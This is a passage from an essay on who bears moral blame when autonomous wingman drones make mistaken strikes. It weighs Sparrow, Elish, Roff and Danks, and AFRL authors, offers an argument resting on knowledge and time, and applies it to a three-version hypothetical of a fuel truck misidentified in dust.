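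*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* replies that Sparrow's argument depends on an incoherent idea. This objection can be developed as a dilemma. If the weapon's software only sorts sensor data into categories, it chooses its targets in no deeper sense than an artillery shell does, and the people who send it are responsible. If the weapon acts for its own reasons, it is hard to see why it should escape blame. Child soldiers are a good counterexample in principle, because they act for reasons without being fully responsible. But there is no good evidence that a CCA has reasons of this kind. Sparrow thought that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were like other long-range weapons, for which the officer who accepts the risk remains responsible. A CCA is much more capable, but being better at recognising a radar does not give it reasons of its own.

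Sparrow's argument therefore does not justify banning today's CCAs. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* concludes that unreliability should affect how, when and where forces use such weapons, but does not support a blanket verdict on them. This more modest conclusion suits CCAs better. A rule against attacking in untested conditions would also make it easier to say who was responsible for such an attack, because somebody would have had to break the rule for it to happen.

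### The nearest human

Matthias and Sparrow worry that nobody will be responsible, while Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that people will blame someone who had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as Elish is quoted in the Observer column *Moral crumple zones*. The column's examples are the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France aircraft, and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car.

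Phrases like "human in the loop" can make people more likely to blame the pilot for what the machine did. They suggest that human judgement can always override the automation, although in practice control is shared, according to University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*. A pilot who approves a drone's attack leaves a record of her decision, while the choices that shaped it, such as the threshold for recommending an attack, may be hard to find in years of design documents. If she also feels like the drone's parent, she may accept blame that belongs to other people.

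However, the nearest human does not always take the blame. After the YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026, General Atomics publicly blamed its own autopilot. Nobody was hurt, so there may have been less pressure to find a culprit than if a drone had killed civilians.

Operators are also sometimes at fault. Elish's definition of a "moral crumple zone" allows for this, because it covers only blame that falls wrongly on someone with limited control. It doesn't excuse a safety driver who fails to watch the road when that is her whole job. Investigators therefore cannot use the concept to decide whether a pilot is innocent. They first have to establish what she knew, how long she had to respond and whether her controls worked.

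### Comrades and tools

A pilot trusts a human wingman for more than his record. She expects him to understand the mission's purpose and to refuse an obviously criminal order. Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, distinguish this kind of trust from trust based only on predictability or reliability, which can apply to any artefact. They argue that reliability is not enough for a truly autonomous weapon in a complex, changing battle. Soldiers would need something closer to the trust they have in each other, which depends on understanding how the other is disposed to act.

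*How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, a set of slides for a talk, defines such a weapon as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention, respond to changes in context, and make plans that go beyond an immediate goal. It also separates the ability to plan from the ability to learn. The Air Force therefore can't avoid Matthias's argument just by stopping a drone's software from learning in use, because the drone may still surprise its pilot by combining familiar actions into a new plan.

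It is doubtful whether anyone could trust a drone as a comrade. A human wingman can feel loyalty and shame, and he shares the danger. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a US Army War College podcast with Lushenko and Henschke, Sparrow says that computers will not be "wracked by regret" and cannot explain to a grieving relative why a son has come home in a body bag. If trust between comrades requires any of this, a pilot who thinks she has that trust with a drone is mistaken.

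*Principles into Practice*, a set of teaching cards on military ethics, responds to Roff and Danks by recommending transparency and continuous evaluation. The cards suggest that operators who understand a weapon's decisions can develop interpersonal trust in it. Both measures are useful, but they only give operators better evidence of what the weapon will do. Trust based on that evidence is still trust in a tool, though it is tied more closely to the situation.

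This may be enough if the Air Force limits what drones do. Pilots do not need a comrade's loyalty from an aircraft that only carries sensors to a preset location. Roff and Danks's argument grows stronger as drones get more discretion over whom to attack, and it gives the Air Force a reason to grant that discretion slowly.

### Responsibility for use

Like Hobbs and Li, Lyons and colleagues, all from AFRL, object to attributing human qualities to AI. They prefer to write that an AI "selects" an action rather than that it "thinks", and they propose replacing "responsible AI" with "responsible use of AI". Responsibility would then lie with the human-machine system, especially the people who develop, test and use it.

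They recommend five kinds of work:

- teaching developers, leaders and users about ethics and the basics of AI
- documenting each trained model and its data
- designing interfaces around what people need and value
- adding software that monitors a model's output and corrects it when it breaks a limit
- training people and AI together.

Documentation bears most directly on blame. A "model card" is a short document that comes with a trained model. For a model trained by reinforcement learning, the card might list the conditions in which engineers tested the model, the conditions in which it may be unreliable, and its failure rates. If a pilot had read on the card that a drone was untested in dust, it would be much harder for her to say she couldn't have known it might fail there.

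The weakness of this position is that nobody can reprimand a human-machine system as they could a person, and the people in it can blame each other or the machine. In *Trust or Bust*, a review of 45 papers, Cools and Maathuis (2024) warn of "organised irresponsibility" when forces use autonomous weapons without clearly defining who is accountable. AFRL also develops such systems, so it has an interest in moving attention from the machine to how people use it.

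Lyons and colleagues say that designers, testers and the leaders of organisations that sell or use AI must be accountable, possibly to outside regulators. Their five recommendations also create tasks for which particular people can be held responsible. If a model card omits a known weakness, for example, investigators can ask who wrote it. But they do not explain how to divide the blame when the card is incomplete, the training is rushed and the pilot is careless all at once.

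### How observers assign blame

The public, juries and fellow officers will form their own opinions, whatever philosophers conclude. Lyons and colleagues summarise several studies in which people judged machines more harshly than humans. In a study by Sundvall and others, a rescuer saved two boaters who had caused an accident rather than their innocent victim, and people blamed a robot rescuer more than a human one. Laakasuo and others found that people judged robot nurses more negatively than human nurses for forcing medication on a patient. In a large survey by Shariff and others, drivers regarded accidents involving autonomous cars as more severe than those caused by humans.

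This is only limited reassurance for pilots. The total amount of blame can grow, so people who blame the drone more may not blame the pilot any less. The studies are about boats, hospitals and cars, and people may judge killing in war differently.

*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* is closer to a pilot's situation because it examined blame when people and artificial teammates fail at a shared task. Participants trusted human-like teammates more than machine-like ones, and lower-ranking teammates more than higher-ranking ones. They blamed a human-like teammate more when it ranked higher. The paper concludes that a human-like machine of lower rank produces the best combination of trust and a sense of responsibility for failures.

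The advice to give a drone a lower rank or a human manner is questionable for the Air Force. Neither makes the drone more reliable, so any trust gained this way is probably miscalibrated. Doing so could also move blame from the machine's makers to the pilot without changing what either of them did. These drones are already usually called "wingmen", which implies a subordinate.

These findings do not show how observers would divide blame among a pilot, her commander, the manufacturer and the machine after a mistaken strike. Even if a clear majority agreed, that would not settle what is fair, since a drone's rank or how badly things turned out may affect their judgment.

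### When is it fair to blame someone for relying on a machine?

The link between trust and blame can be stated as a short argument:

1. It is fair to blame an operator for relying on a machine only if she could have known that it was unreliable in that situation.
2. It is fair only if she also had time to act on that knowledge.
3. So if she lacked either the knowledge or the time, it is unfair to blame her for relying on it.

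The two conditions are close to Matthias's requirements of knowledge and control. The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises need some repair.

The first premise is rightly about what the operator could have known, rather than what she knew. Otherwise a pilot could avoid blame by skipping her briefings. The premise is also rightly about the particular situation, because a general notice that the software sometimes makes mistakes would not let her know that it confuses lorries with missile launchers in dust. If such a notice were enough, the Air Force could make pilots liable for all the software's mistakes by displaying it on their screens.

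Hobbs and Li note that people generally start by assuming that automation is perfect. A service that tells its pilots nothing about a drone's limits should therefore expect them to trust the drone too much.

A mistake does not by itself show that the operator trusted the machine too much. Suppose a drone identifies targets correctly 98 per cent of the time and the pilot knows this. If she relies on 200 identifications, she should expect about four to be wrong, even though her trust matches the drone's accuracy. Whether it was justified to accept a 2 per cent error rate is mainly a question for the people who approved the weapon.

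The premise fails when nobody knows how reliable the machine is. A pilot who sends a drone to attack in conditions where no one has tested it could not have known that it was unreliable there, because it might have worked perfectly. But if she knew it was untested, she risked other people's lives. The premise should therefore say "unreliable or untested".

A pilot is also sometimes right to rely on an unreliable machine. If a drone has a 60 per cent chance of stopping an incoming missile and she has a 30 per cent chance, she should leave it to the drone. Nobody should blame her if it misses, because blame is fair only if she had a better option.

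The second premise concerns time, which may be very short in air combat. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a drone that rapidly gives its pilot a list of targets, including a civilian aircraft wrongly tagged as a threat. In the rush, she might overlook the error. Sparrow expected the problem to get worse. He argued that there would often be less time for vital decisions than a human needs, and that enemies would attack the communication links that human oversight depends on.

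A good objection to the excuse of lacking time is that refusing takes almost none, so a pilot who cannot check a target can still decline to attack it. The strength of this objection depends on the drone's design. If the drone needs her consent, doing nothing prevents the attack, so lack of time explains why she did not check the target but not why she approved the attack. If the drone will attack unless she vetoes it, doing nothing lets the attack go ahead, and lack of time is a much better excuse. Refusing can also lead to deaths when the target seems about to fire.

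An operator may also be to blame for having too little time. A pilot who volunteers to direct eight drones after struggling with four is partly responsible for being overwhelmed. If her commander assigned her the eight drones, the commander bears that responsibility instead. Investigators therefore have to look at decisions made hours or months before the attack as well as those made in the last few seconds.

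It is fair to blame an operator for relying on a machine only if she could have known that it was unreliable or untested in that situation, had a better option, and either had time to take that option or was at fault for not having time. Even then, she may not deserve blame if she had a good excuse, such as a direct order based on better information.

### A hypothetical case: one mistaken attack in three versions

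Suppose a drone's software labels a vehicle as a missile launcher that is about to fire at a friendly aircraft. Dust is blowing around the vehicle, and nobody has tested the software in dust. The drone needs the pilot's consent to attack, and she gives it. The vehicle is actually a fuel truck, and the strike kills its driver.

- **Warned:** That morning's briefing told the pilot to check the camera image before accepting any label in dust. She had 40 seconds, and checking takes ten, but she did not look.
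- **Not warned:** The testers knew that they had not tried the software in dust, but nobody told the squadron.
- **Warned but overloaded:** The pilot heard the same briefing. Then three requests arrived within 15 seconds while she was evading a missile, and she approved them all without looking.

None of the authors discusses this case, so the table shows what their arguments seem to imply.

| Position | Warned | Not warned | Warned but overloaded |
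|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias | The pilot, who had both knowledge and control | Whoever failed to disclose the limit | Perhaps nobody, since the pilot had little control |
| Sparrow | The pilot, and the commander who accepted a known risk | The makers or testers if they were negligent, otherwise the commander, perhaps unfairly | Mainly the commander who sent the drone despite its known limit |
| Elish | The pilot, to the extent that she had real control | Those who withheld the information, though the pilot may absorb their blame | Those who designed the task, though the briefing makes the pilot look guilty |
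| Roff and Danks | The pilot, who trusted the drone outside the conditions it was known to handle | Those who asked her to trust it without good grounds | Those who left her no choice but to trust it like a comrade |
| Lyons and colleagues | Mainly the pilot, as a user who ignored the drone's limits | Developers, testers and leaders who failed to document or teach the limit | Those responsible for the interface, the training and the workload |
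| Knowledge and time | The pilot | Not the pilot | Not the pilot for failing to check, but possibly for consenting |

The positions differ less than their conclusions suggest. Under all of them, the pilot is at least partly responsible if she ignored a specific warning that she had time to heed, and none gives a good reason to blame her if nobody had warned her. The second version doesn't even involve a true responsibility gap, because somebody knew about the missing tests and could have passed the information on. A gap would appear only if the testers had tested the software thoroughly in dust and it then failed in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

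It is harder to judge the overloaded pilot. Checking all three requests would have taken 30 seconds and she had 15, so she could have completed only one check. If she had picked a request at random, she would have had a one-in-three chance of catching the mistake. It is unfair to blame her for not checking all three. She could have refused them all, but if the labels had been right, another crew might have died as a result. How much she is to blame for consenting depends on how likely she should have thought it was that the labels were wrong. She had been told in the briefing not to accept a label in dust without checking the camera image, but nobody could have told her how often such labels were wrong, because testers had never tried the software in dust.

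The commander has a weaker excuse, because she had time to think. If she knew about both the dust and the number of drones, she could have kept them away from the area, assigned fewer to each pilot or forbidden attacks in dust. She might reply that she trusted her superiors' decision to field the drones. In the podcast, Lushenko says his research with Sparrow found that senior officers have learned to support capabilities they do not trust, because military leaders believe these will be decisive. An officer who distrusts a drone may not know about a particular fault, but if she sends it anyway, she should at least have asked what it had been tested for, and she cannot fairly leave the pilot to find out.
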